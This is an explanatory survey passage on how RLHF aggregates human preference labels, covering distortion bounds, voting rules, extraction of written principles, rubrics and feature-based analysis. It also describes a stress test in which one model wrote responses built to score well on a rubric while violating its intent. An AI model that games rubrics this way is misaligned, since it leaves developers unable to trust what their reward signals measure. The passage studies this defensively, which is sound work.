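Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured the possible loss, assuming that each person values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model with sharpness k. At k = 5, someone who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time. A training method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users could have got twice as much value on average.

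Some distortion is inevitable when each person gives one label. Suppose a fifth of people value response *a* at 1 and everything else at 0, and the rest value *a* at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At k = 5, every comparison splits almost exactly 50/50, because the minority nearly always picks *a* and the majority picks the alternative only 62% of the time. Nothing in the labels distinguishes *a* from the other responses. Yet its average value is 0.2, and theirs is 0.08. The general limit for any rule is:

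distortion ≥ (k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

At k = 5 this is about 2.5. If nothing kept the language model near its starting point, ordinary pooled training would have a distortion of at most the square of that, or 6.4.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model can make the distortion much worse. Suppose nearly all the comparisons involve a popular response *c*, which the starting model almost never writes. The scores of *a* and *b* then depend on how badly each loses to *c*, and may put the two in the wrong order. Since the penalty keeps the trained model from writing *c*, the model has to choose between *a* and *b* using these scores. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion can then grow exponentially with k. One precaution is to collect labels on responses that the model being trained is likely to write, although they leave open how much this would help.

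They also show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the theoretical minimum. It looks for a mixture of responses that at least ties, on average, with any other mixture the penalty allows, and it does so without scores. Without a penalty, this is a voting rule called maximal lotteries. When one response beats every rival by a majority, as *a* does in the three-answer example, the rule always selects it. When majorities form a cycle, the rule gives each response in the cycle some probability.

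These figures are worst cases, and the shortfall in practice may be far smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated training on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They assumed completely consistent choices, for which the theory guarantees nothing. For whichever of six overlapping groups Nash learning served worst, the best single mixture of coffees would have been 1.28 times as good, on average, as the one it produced. The figure was only 1.12 for a mixture that gave all four coffees equal probability, though the group it served worst may have been a different one. The study didn't include Bradley–Terry training, the usual method.

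### Other rules and their premises

No rule avoids the problem altogether. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem to RLHF. With three or more options, no voting rule can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences, avoid making one person a dictator, and rank any two options only by how people compare those two. The Borda count fails the last condition, and majority voting fails the first because a majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A.

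Theorems about elections may not carry over to reward models, which must also score responses that nobody compared. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda count always respects unanimity, but a reward model that can only combine a fixed set of features may not. Halpern and colleagues explain that such a model must fit all the comparisons at once, so it may rank two responses the opposite way from every annotator if that helps it fit more influential comparisons elsewhere.

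The table applies the main alternatives to the three-answer example.

| Rule | Premise | Result in the example | Extra information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooling | Success against the whole field matters most | Trial month | None |
| Majority vote or maximal lottery | A majority should prevail, however little it cares | Independence | Reliable percentages for each pair |
| Average benefit | Stronger preferences should count for more | Depends on how much each side cares | Links between labels, or annotator types |
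| Protecting the worst-off | Nobody should do too badly | Trial month, if a last choice is the worst outcome | A way to compare benefits between people |
| A chosen jury | Some people's judgment has a better claim | Depends on the jury | Who the annotators are |
| Proportional answers | Influence should match numbers | Independence 60% of the time, trial month 40% | The size of each camp |
| Separate models | People should get what their group prefers | Independence for one group, trial month for the other | Which group each user belongs to |

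The argument for average benefit often starts from a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) uses to justify its target. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both follow the standard axioms for choosing between risky prospects, that society treats people alike, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Under these conditions, society must rank outcomes by the sum of people's utilities. Someone who thinks that small gains to many people can't make up for a large loss to one person will reject one of these conditions.

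Protecting the worst-off raises a technical problem as well as a moral question. Adding ten to all of one person's scores changes none of her predicted choices, but it could change who counts as worst off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's scores avoid this kind of ambiguity. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off must therefore choose a baseline. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) use a coin toss between the two responses as the baseline. They estimated the preferences of 2,387 Community Alignment annotators and found that pooled training would leave some of them worse off than the coin toss would. Guaranteeing every annotator a minimum benefit prevented this but lowered the average benefit, mostly because satisfying a few annotators took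 a lot away from the others. The guarantee could also protect careless annotators, so a developer would need to screen them out first.

With a jury, a developer chooses explicitly whose preferences count. For the care question, they might give half the weight to people who have cared for a frail parent and half to older people who might move into a home. Ordinary pooling also weights people, but implicitly, because those who give more labels have more influence. In the example, the winner would change if enough extra annotators were recruited from the independence camp to raise its share from 60% to 70%.

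Proportional rules let the model give different answers at different times. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a family of them and shows that all but the limiting case can violate majority preferences. Separate models give different answers to different users. The method of Brodkey and colleagues handles users who belong to several groups at once. In the coffee simulation, the average figure for the group it served worst was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for the group Nash learning served worst. The researchers chose the groups partly because their tastes differed, and had only four coffees to allocate. A developer would have to decide which groups deserve their own answers and find out which of them each user belongs to.

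### The case for the simple rule

The best argument for ordinary pooling is that it requires very little and often gives the same answer as rules that require more. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count ranks responses by average benefit if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every response. That may be roughly true of many comparisons about clarity or accuracy, where disagreement is mostly noise. Pooling also needs no personal information about annotators or users. Among rules that award points for each place in a ranking, the Borda count is essentially the only one that a developer can calculate from pairwise percentages.

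When people do disagree about values, a compromise can be a sensible default for a model that advises millions of strangers. The father's family might well be happier with a trial month than with an answer that 40% of people like least. A majority rule would ignore how the minority ranks the alternatives, and a rule that gives more weight to strong preferences would give people a reason to exaggerate.

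Wojtowicz and colleagues offer another defence of pooling. If the model answers in proportion to its scores, without further optimisation, pooled training benefits each person exactly as much, on average, as picking a random annotator for each question and following her choice. Annotators who label equally often then have equal influence, and if everyone labels consistently, nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences. The result assumes that people's values are weighted sums of known features and that users ask the same mix of questions as the annotators saw.

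This defence weakens as developers optimise harder. A model that always gives the highest-scoring answer no longer resembles a random annotator, and annotators can then gain by lying. In the three-answer example, the independence camp could falsely label the duty answer as better than the trial month. The trial month's average win rate would fall from 70% to 40%, and independence would win with 60%. Hired annotators may have little reason to do this, but an organised group of users voting on a public site might.

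The case for the simple rule is therefore strongest when the generated responses cover the reasonable options without many near-duplicates, and when the penalty keeps optimisation modest. An auditor can check how much the rule matters by sampling prompts with several responses each, estimating the win rate for every pair, and calculating both the Borda winner and the majority winner. If the two winners are the same on nearly every prompt, the choice between the two rules hardly matters. Where they differ, the auditor should report both winners and state the premise that favours each.

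## Turning labels into written principles

A rule for pooling labels adds a value premise to those behind the annotators' choices. A dataset may contain tens of thousands of pairs, which makes it hard for an auditor to find the annotators' premises by reading them. Several recent methods instead have a language model read pairs and write a short list of principles that would explain the choices.

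### How Inverse Constitutional AI works

Constitutional AI uses a written list of principles to label responses. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) tries to recover such a list from existing labels. It aims to find a small set of principles that lets a language model, given no other information about the annotators, reproduce as many of the original labels as possible.

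The method shows a language model one pair at a time, along with the annotator's choice, and prompts it for the most likely rules behind that choice, each in ten words or fewer. For the care question, the model might propose "Select the response that respects the parent's independence" and "Select the response that offers practical suggestions". A second prompt describes the annotator as looking for bad responses, because a single prompt tended not to produce both flattering and unflattering rules.

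Many pairs produce nearly the same rule. An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers, and rules with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering algorithm groups similar rules, and the method keeps one rule at random from each group. The language model then applies every remaining rule to every pair and votes for A, B or "not applicable". The method drops rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top few, usually five. In the final check, a language model labels the pairs again using only these rules.

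The ranking favours broad principles over accurate ones. Suppose that, of 1,000 pairs, one principle applies to 200 and matches the annotators' choice in 140, while another applies to 900 and matches in 500. The narrow principle is right 70% of the time and scores 140 − 60 = 80. The broad one is right 56% of the time and scores 500 − 400 = 100, so it ranks higher. A premise about frail parents would probably never reach the ranking, because few datasets have a tenth of their pairs on that subject. An auditor looking for such a premise has to run the method on a subset of relevant prompts or lower the threshold.

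### Tests with known principles

Findeis and colleagues began with labels they had generated from their own rules. They built three datasets of 30 pairs each, with ten pairs for each of three rules. The first dataset used arbitrary tastes, such as cats over dogs and lemon ice cream over raspberry. In the second, the labels favored truthful, helpful and polite answers, as language models already do. The third reversed those labels. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced the labels, averaged over six runs.

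| Rules behind the labels | Without a list | With the extracted list |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary tastes | 38% | 87% |
| Truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92% |
| False, useless and rude answers | 0% | 84% |

The lists clearly carried information about the labels, since the model would never have picked the rude answers without a list. But the test was easy, because each rule accounted for a third of the data and the researchers checked the lists on the same 30 pairs used to generate them.

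Most of the success came from testing the candidate principles. When the researchers skipped that step and picked principles at random from the clusters, the three figures fell to 52%, 69% and 31%. So a language model's first guess about why someone chose a response is poor evidence by itself, even if it sounds sensible.

The lists may also have revealed a mistake in the paper's description of its data. The paper gives one of the arbitrary tastes as green over blue, but its example lists favour blue, and the best of them reproduced 97% of the labels. Since a third of the pairs were about colour, it could hardly have done so unless the labels favoured blue too.

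### Results on real labels

Real labels are harder to explain, and a good score is harder to interpret. AlpacaEval is a dataset of 648 pairs, each labelled by four people. In each run, Findeis and colleagues extracted a list of principles from 65 pairs and tested it on 65 others. GPT-4o reproduced 68.5% of the majority labels with a list and 72.6% without one, a difference of about three of the 65 test pairs. Developers have already trained models like GPT-4o on people's general preferences, so a model can score well whatever list it receives, and the 68.5% is not evidence that the list is right.

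When the researchers reversed the AlpacaEval labels, GPT-4o scored 26.9% without a list of principles and 66.4% with one. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 39.5% with the same lists. The GPT-4o result shows that the method can recover preferences the model doesn't share, but real datasets seldom resemble this reversed one.

The wording of the extracted principles also needs care. In half of the runs on the ordinary AlpacaEval labels, the list included a preference for verbose or redundant responses. Probably few annotators wanted redundancy. They may have wanted detail, which was described unflatteringly because the prompt asked about bad responses.

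In a larger test, the researchers selected principles that looked like biases and applied them to 5,115 pairs from Chatbot Arena and 7,490 from PRISM. A preference for overly lengthy responses matched 57% to 58% of the choices in both datasets and applied to 97% of the pairs. A preference for neutrality over information is closer to a value premise. It matched 58% of the PRISM choices to which it applied, but only 41% of those in Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues warn that labels may still reflect a harmful principle that doesn't appear on a list.

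The researchers also used the method to look for reasons why PRISM annotators in one region ranked a Mistral model unusually high and those in another ranked a Llama model unusually low. They extracted lists from 30 pairs in which the first group chose Mistral and, separately, from 80 pairs in which the second group rejected Llama.

| Labels from | Own group's list | No list | Other group's list |
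|---|---|---|---|
| Group that liked Mistral | 77.2% | 58.3% | 50.0% |
| Group that disliked Llama | 61.5% | 57.1% | 37.9% |

The first group's lists repeatedly included a preference for concise answers, while the second group's often included a preference for more detail. But Mistral wrote the winning response in all 30 pairs, so the first group's list may only describe how Mistral's answers differ from other models', not what people in that region value. Anyone who chose Mistral, in any region, might have produced the same list. A fairer comparison would use pairs that both groups had labelled, or at least check the list against other regions' votes for Mistral. The researchers also had too few pairs to set any aside for testing.

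The risk of overfitting is clearest when principles are written for individual users. Lists of three principles matched 93% and 94% of two Chatbot Arena users' choices, but those users had given only 12 and 9 labels. One of the principles was to provide context about the word "plagiarism".

### Better candidates

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, later tried to improve the principles that the language model proposes. They found that many were too specific, including one that favoured engaging with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. They asked the model for more general principles, kept the one nearest the centre of each cluster instead of a random one, and showed the model three similar pairs at once. On pairs with a large gap in quality ratings, the share of labels reproduced rose from 71.2% to 76.2%. Including the ratings in the prompt,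 along with the first two changes, gave 76.8%. Developers who reduce the strength of a preference to "chosen" and "rejected" therefore discard information that an auditor could use.

On ordinary HH-RLHF labels about harm, the changes left the figure at just under 61%. An irrelevant list, with principles such as preferring cats to dogs, scored 56.6% on the same labels, about four percentage points below the extracted principles.

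*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) uses the reasons that some annotators write down. In its example, a user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and both responses ask for clarification. The annotator preferred the longer response and wrote that the shorter one, which asked the user to rephrase in English, sounded snarky and dismissive. A model that saw only the label could easily have concluded that the annotator valued thoroughness. Written reasons are fallible too, as Wu's experiment with swapped choices showed, but they suggest candidate principles that the label alone would not.

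Bell and colleagues also point out that labels rarely reveal principles that the models already follow, such as safety, because the paired responses seldom differ on them. Safety came up in 2.5% of the written reasons they examined, but in 10.7% of PRISM participants' general statements about how AI should behave. They therefore take half of their principles from such statements. Of 51 people surveyed, 41 preferred the resulting list to one from Inverse Constitutional AI, mostly for its emphasis on facts, safety and fairness. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, neither list scored clearly higher. The survey doesn't test which list better explains the labels, and it can't separate the effect of the written reasons from that of the general statements.

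### A list is not a decision rule

All these methods give an auditor a list of principles and an accuracy figure. Clifford and colleagues argue that the accuracy doesn't depend on the list alone, because the list doesn't specify how to combine its principles. They distinguish three roles. The discoverer is the model that proposes principles. The annotator model is a language model, not one of the people who gave the labels. It applies each principle to each pair of responses and votes for A, B or neither. The executor turns the list into a verdict. It can be a simple rule, such as a majority of the annotator model's votes, or a language-model judge that reads the whole list with both responses and picks a response.

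Suppose a discoverer extracts three principles from labels on questions about ageing parents:

1. Select the response that respects the parent's wishes.
2. Select the response that better protects the parent from harm.
3. Select the response that gives more practical suggestions.

Response A stresses the father's independence and suggests a handrail and a visiting carer. Response B tells his children to act before he has a serious fall. The annotator model chooses A under the first and third principles and B under the second, so A wins the majority vote.

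Suppose that on earlier pairs the harm principle matched 71% of the labels to which it applied, the wishes principle 58%, and the practical-suggestions principle 60%. An executor that uses what Clifford and colleagues call a priority vote follows the most accurate applicable principle, so it picks B. An executor that weights each vote by the log-odds of its accuracy also picks B, because the harm principle's vote has a weight of ln(0.71/0.29) = 0.90 and the two votes for A add up to 0.73. If the harm principle had matched only 65% of the labels, its weight would be 0.62 and the weighted vote would pick A. A language-model judge could pick either response, depending on how much weight its training gave to safety.

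These executors all use the same three principles. An auditor who published the list would report that annotators value safety, practical advice and a parent's wishes, and hardly anyone would object. But the list omits the premise that families would dispute, which is whether a frail parent's wishes matter more than his safety.

Even the votes depend on interpretation. If the father wants to stay at home but has also said he doesn't want to worry his daughter, two annotator models could read "the parent's wishes" in opposite ways. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares this with law, where applying any text to a particular case requires interpretation. A flat list of principles lacks the hierarchy of laws, binding precedents and accepted strategies for reading a text that legal systems use to limit the interpreter's freedom.

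### How much the executor matters

Clifford and colleagues measured the effect on AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, using six language models and lists of 30 principles. They also tested a refined method, ICAI+, which discards weak candidates early and has the discoverer rewrite middling ones using pairs where those candidates succeeded and pairs where they failed. The rewritten principles often include exceptions (for example, concrete detail is preferred unless the user asks for brevity), so the list contains part of the decision rule.

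| Measure | Original method | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out labels reproduced by a language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Held-out labels reproduced by a majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Judge and majority vote give the same verdict | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Two models agree on whether a principle applies | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Two models agree on which response it favours | 72.2% | 73.0% |

With the original principles, the judge and the majority vote gave opposite verdicts on more than a quarter of the pairs. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed on about 53% of the pairs, so the principles do constrain the verdicts, but much less than a reader would expect from their plain wording. With the refined principles, the two methods were almost equally accurate, so an auditor could use the majority vote, which anyone can check by hand, and lose little accuracy. The two methods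 still disagreed on more than a fifth of the pairs.

The judge's original lead probably came partly from its own preferences. Many of the original principles hardly ever applied. In one list for AlpacaEval, the median principle applied to 0.4% of the training pairs, matching the label on every one, and to none of the held-out pairs. When so few principles apply, a majority vote has almost no votes to count, but a judge can still choose a response using its existing preferences.

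For PRISM, a DeepSeek model's list favoured understanding the user's concern and attending to relationships, while GPT-4o mini's list favoured inviting the user to elaborate, more detailed cleaning steps and advice on managing cash flow. Judges reproduced 65.7% of the held-out labels with the first list and 66.0% with the second. An auditor who had only the first might have concluded that PRISM's annotators cared about empathy, while one who had only the second might have concluded, with equal statistical support, that they cared about practicality. Since very few conversations concern cleaning or cash flow, the judges must have decided most pairs on other grounds.

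Accuracy on the training labels is even less informative, because the researchers chose each list to maximise the majority vote's accuracy on those labels. That accuracy was 69.5% on the training labels and almost nine percentage points lower on held-out labels.

Clifford and colleagues also tried small decision trees, which would show which principle settled each pair. With the original principles, the trees reproduced only 58.0% of the held-out labels. This may be partly because a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) end points to copy a majority vote over an odd number d of principles, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A tree small enough to read can rank a few principles by priority, but it can't combine many weak votes.

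The evidence on whether principles transfer between models is more mixed. A model applying the same principle again agreed with itself 80.5% of the time, compared with 72.2% agreement between models, so some of the disagreement between models is just inconsistency. Much of the rest involved the smaller models. DeepSeek v3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o agreed with each other 78% to 80% of the time, though their self-agreement may also be above the 80.5% average. Today's best models are considerably stronger than any in the study and might agree more often on what a principle means. Even then, the list wouldn't specify how to weigh one principle against another. Models could also agree because of shared training, and their interpretation might not match what the annotators meant.

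### Rubrics drawn from preference data

Developers increasingly score responses with rubrics, and some now derive reusable rubrics from preference labels. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) tested several such methods, including their own. Theirs uses a language model to list 5 to 15 criteria on which the two responses in each pair differ, then merges thousands of these into about 20. They measured how many of a rubric's criteria apply to a typical prompt, and whether the criteria apply more often to prompts from the dataset they were derived from than to prompts from elsewhere.

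| Rubric | Criteria that apply to a typical prompt | Difference between own and foreign prompts | Held-out labels predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 63% | −4.6 points | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3% | +2 points | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, as first extracted | 58% | +7.5 points | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, after selection | 34% | +8 points | 68.6% |

The first two columns come from one dataset, UltraFeedback, whose labels an AI model supplied. The last averages four datasets and three judges.

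The four criteria from Inverse Constitutional AI applied slightly more often to prompts from other datasets than to prompts from the dataset they were derived from. Criteria that general might fit almost any dataset, so an auditor learns little from them about this one. PReMISE's criteria were more specific to their source, but a criterion can match a dataset's subject matter without reflecting what its annotators valued. For example, a criterion about safe home adaptations would apply mostly to conversations about care, whichever response the annotators preferred.

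Auto-Rubric, an earlier method, predicted labels best despite low coverage. On average, fewer than one of its 20 criteria applied to a prompt, so most of the verdicts must have come from the judge rather than the rubric. With the smallest judge, even the selected PReMISE rubric predicted labels less well than no rubric.

The selection step that raised PReMISE from 65.0% to 68.6% removed criteria that often distinguished the two responses but did not reliably favour the chosen one. Length is a typical example, because responses often differ in length but the longer one may win only about half the time. An auditor who asks a model how responses differ will collect many such criteria, and should not list them as preferences until the labels show which side people tend to choose.

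A rubric that predicts labels may also be easy to exploit. Roy and colleagues had one model write responses meant to score well on a criterion while violating its intent, and had a second model check whether each response succeeded. With the first version of the rubric, 46.4% of these attempts succeeded. Rewriting the criteria reduced this to 36.0% with little loss of agreement between judges. A developer who plans to train on an extracted list needs this test, because training will reward responses that exploit the same loopholes.

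### What to report with a list

An auditor who publishes extracted principles should name the discoverer, the annotator model and the executor, and include their prompts, because small instructions can affect the results. The Inverse Constitutional AI prompt includes an instruction to choose at random if no principle applies. Clifford and colleagues instead prompted the judge to decide which response is better overall, which invites it to use its own preferences.

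The report should measure accuracy on pairs that were not used to write or choose the principles, and compare it with the same judge's accuracy when given no list and when given an irrelevant one. At 65% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points with 65 test pairs and 5 points with 400, so small tests can't show that one list is better than another.

Each principle also needs its own figures. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, provide a toolkit that reports a principle's strength, which combines how often it applies with how far its agreement with the labels exceeds chance. Because the toolkit shuffles the order of the responses, chance agreement is 50%, and the measure becomes:

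strength = (2 × accuracy − 1) × share of pairs where the principle applies

This is the ranking score of Inverse Constitutional AI divided by the number of pairs, so the narrow and broad principles in the earlier example have strengths of 0.08 and 0.10. An auditor should also report accuracy and coverage separately, since a narrow, accurate premise can have the same strength as a broad, less accurate one. In general Chatbot Arena data, the preference for more verbose responses had a strength of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.18), and the preference for more factually correct ones had a strength of 0.11. The toolkit also corrects for the number of principles tested. Without this correction, an auditor who tested 400 principles with no real effect at the usual 5% significance level would expect about 20 to pass.

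None of these figures shows that annotators used the principle. Measuring features directly, without a written list, has the same limitation. The auditor should run the discovery step several times, preferably with different models, and publish the lists that fit the labels about equally well. A principle that appears in all of them deserves more confidence than one that appears once, although models with similar training may produce the same wrong principle.

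*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) treats a written rule as ambiguous to the extent that readers would disagree about which cases comply with it. An auditor can use this idea to check a principle's wording. Several people could judge whether each of a few dozen responses "respects the parent's wishes". If they disagree about the case of the father who doesn't want to worry his daughter, the principle needs rewording before anyone counts votes on it.

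The report should also include the pairs on which executors or annotator models disagree. Clifford and colleagues suggest inspecting these more closely, because they show where a principle is vague or the list lacks a way to settle a conflict. For the care question, the auditor could ask annotators to compare responses that differ only in how they weigh the father's wishes against his safety. If most annotators favor his wishes, the auditor can add that priority to the list and record how many disagreed.

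## Measuring which features of responses win votes

Methods that extract written principles start from a language model's guesses about why people chose as they did. An auditor can instead measure features of the responses, such as whether an answer gives practical steps or declines to take a view, and calculate how often responses with each feature win. A regression then predicts the votes from these features, and anyone can read its weights.

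### Classifying text by a fixed list of values

The simplest approach is to fix a list of values in advance and look for them in the data. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) did this for three datasets in *Value Imprint*. They searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy, for papers on "human value" and grouped the papers into seven categories. Five researchers then read 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF, each containing a user's messages and the AI's replies, and assigned each text to one category. Information seeking (37%) and wisdom or knowledge (31%) accounted for two thirds of the texts. The rest were assigned to duty, civility, empathy, well-being, and justice or rights, the last of which was the rarest at 3%.

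Obi and colleagues used these labels to train a small language model as a classifier, then ran it on all three datasets. In a sample of 500 results, it chose the right category 84% of the time, though it was noticeably worse at recognising empathy and well-being. Wisdom or knowledge was the most common category in every dataset, and justice or rights was the least common. The researchers concluded that the datasets lean towards useful information and away from prosocial and civic values.

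That conclusion describes what the conversations are about. It doesn't describe what annotators preferred, as a comparison of HH-RLHF's chosen and rejected texts makes clear:

| Category | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom or knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% |

The gap between the two columns equals the share of pairs in which only the chosen text has the category, minus the share in which only the rejected text has it. For wisdom or knowledge, the gap is 0.13 percentage points, or about 220 of 169,000 pairs.

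The columns match so closely because both texts in a pair contain the same conversation up to the final reply, and the category mostly depends on what the user wants. The daughter's message about her father asks for practical advice, so the answer stressing independence and the one stressing duty could both count as information seeking. The classifier also used at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of each text. If texts were cut at the end, as is usual, long conversations often lost the entire final reply. Obi and colleagues didn't use people's choices for the other two datasets. In one, they classified the first answer to each question, whether or not it had won, and in the other, they classified single answers that had no rival.

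Such a classification is still useful for showing which subjects the conversations cover. If under 2% of conversations concern rights, few labels can bear on premises about rights. Reading the texts also turned up chosen replies that complied with hostile requests, including one about making society worse for women.

To learn about preferences, an auditor has to compare the two responses in each pair, as Sharma and colleagues did with their two dozen features. But an auditor who lists the features in advance can only test the ones they thought of. For example, annotators in Community Alignment reacted to whether a response "recommends hidden, off-the-beaten-path options", which an auditor would be unlikely to include in a list of human values.

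### Finding features without a list

Movva and colleagues first find the differences between responses, then name them. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers. Subtracting B's list from A's gives a representation of how the two responses differ and largely cancels out whatever they share, such as the subject of ageing parents.

These 1,536 differences mean nothing to a reader, so the next step is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a dense numerical representation as a few active features. It approximates the difference between the embeddings e(A) and e(B) as a weighted sum of 32 fixed patterns:

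e(A) − e(B) ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + ... + z₃₂v₃₂

Training finds the patterns v that best approximate the whole dataset while keeping only about four of the 32 values z nonzero in a typical pair. This constraint forces each pattern to represent a difference that recurs across many pairs. A positive z means response A has more of the feature, a negative z means B has more, and zero means the responses don't differ in it. For the care question, a pair might have a positive value on a feature for leaving decisions to the individual, a negative value on one for family obligations, and zeros nearly everywhere else. This stage doesn't use the preference labels.

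Using 32 features is a judgment call. With 128, the number of distinct, nameable features in Community Alignment rose from 24 to 72, but a larger share of the features were redundant and they predicted votes no better. An auditor looking for an uncommon premise may still prefer the longer list. Even with 128 features, a subject that comes up in one pair in a thousand is unlikely to get its own feature, so examining questions about frail parents would require a separate run on the relevant prompts.

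### Naming the features and checking the names

To name a feature, Movva and colleagues took five pairs where its value was very high and asked GPT-5 what distinguished the responses. They repeated this with different examples to get five candidate names. For each name, a smaller model went through 300 other pairs and recorded whether the name fitted response A better (+1), response B better (−1) or neither (0). The correlation between these answers and the feature's values is the name's fidelity. They kept the name with the highest fidelity, and dropped the feature if even that correlation could plausibly have arisen by chance.

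On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. Only 13 did when the researchers replaced the sparse autoencoder with the embedding's most variable numbers, and 5 when they replaced it with principal components, a standard way of summarising data. They also repeated the analysis of HH-RLHF with a different embedding model and with a different random start, and got similar features both times.

The check is easy to pass, however, since with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.18 is enough. The average fidelity was 0.33, so a typical name accounts for about a ninth of the variation in its feature. Fidelity is low partly because the checking model can give only three answers while the features take a range of values, but a name may also miss much of what its feature responds to. In PRISM, one feature's name is roughly "neutral, impersonal tone; avoids first-person opinions" and another's is "avoids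 personal opinions; uses a neutral, informational tone". The first is associated with winning slightly more often and the second with winning less often. The smaller effect may be noise, but a reader could not tell from the names alone how the two features differ.

Three machine-learning researchers outside the project rated 47 features that predicted votes. They found all 47 understandable and 41 helpful. These ratings suggest that people can understand the features' names, but they don't show whether the names are accurate. Movva and colleagues recommend treating each name as a starting point and, before relying on it, reading response pairs with high, middling and low values of the feature.

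### What a dataset is able to measure

The features found so far are measurable preferences, meaning that they differ between paired responses often enough to tell from the dataset whether people favour them. An expressed preference is a measurable preference that also predicts which response annotators chose. To find these, Movva and colleagues fitted a regression for each feature, using the same model as in their analysis of individual annotators but with a single slope b for everyone. The slope multiplies z, the feature's value in a pair, and a separate term controls for the difference in length between the two responses.

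The regression also shows why a value can't be recovered from a dataset if the paired responses never differ on it. If z is zero in every pair, b is always multiplied by zero, so any b fits the labels equally well and the preference is unidentified, however strongly the annotators hold it.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that a value that determined every label had almost no effect on training when the responses hardly differed on it. When they sampled four answers to an everyday prompt from a language model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets on average included an answer that expressed traditional values. They then had an AI judge label PRISM's response pairs according to a single value, for example by always picking the more traditional answer. Models fine-tuned on these labels scored little better on that value than the original models, winning close to half of the comparisons.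 When the researchers kept the same prompts and judge but used candidate answers written to represent diverse values, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of the comparisons.

*Value Drifts* (2025) found a similar lack of contrast in HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The preferred and rejected responses took nearly the same stances on value-laden questions, and most pairs differed in length, tone or writing style. An auditor who finds no moral preferences in such a dataset learns very little about the annotators, because the responses gave them few differences in values to choose between. Since the first two steps of Movva and colleagues' method don't use labels, a developer can run them before paying any annotators, and generate new responses if the existing ones don't differ in relevant ways.

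### What annotators voted for

Movva and colleagues applied the full method to seven datasets, after removing prompts with objectively correct answers. They report each effect as response A's predicted win rate when it has more of the feature than response B, minus its predicted win rate when it has less, with length held constant. An effect of −34 points means that a response with the feature wins about 33% of the time against one without it, and loses about 67%.

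| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
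| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 | 22% |
| Community Alignment | Practical suggestions, without ethical or systemic critique | +36 | 24% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

Holding length constant is also a choice. It keeps features off the list that predict votes only because they correlate with length. But practical steps take words to write, so if annotators like the steps, the regression can attribute part of that preference to length and understate the effect of the steps.

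Refusals had the largest effect in Chatbot Arena. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one response properly refused a toxic request and the other wrote sexual or otherwise harmful content. Voters almost always chose the harmful response. People on the site vote on answers to their own prompts, so most of those who judged the refusals had asked for the content, and their votes don't measure the public's view of refusals.

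HH-RLHF's crowd workers disliked expressions of uncertainty, perhaps because they held the sensible premise that an assistant should answer when it can. A reward model could instead learn the cruder premise that doubt is bad, and Movva and colleagues note earlier evidence that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident. PRISM's annotators marked down answers that refused to take any view and also answers that were too sure of one. A premise inferred from the first effect alone, such as "models should share their opinions", would miss the second.

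Some preferences reverse between datasets. Each dataset has its own features, so to compare the datasets, the researchers had a language model check 10,000 pairs from each for the same dozen features. Flippant jokes won votes on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but lost them in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured a critical stance that emphasises harms, but Community Alignment's annotators disliked it. An informal tone did well in Chatbot Arena but had the largest negative effect of the dozen features in PRISM. Developers often mix datasets for training, which may cause opposite preferences to cancel out or combine unpredictably.

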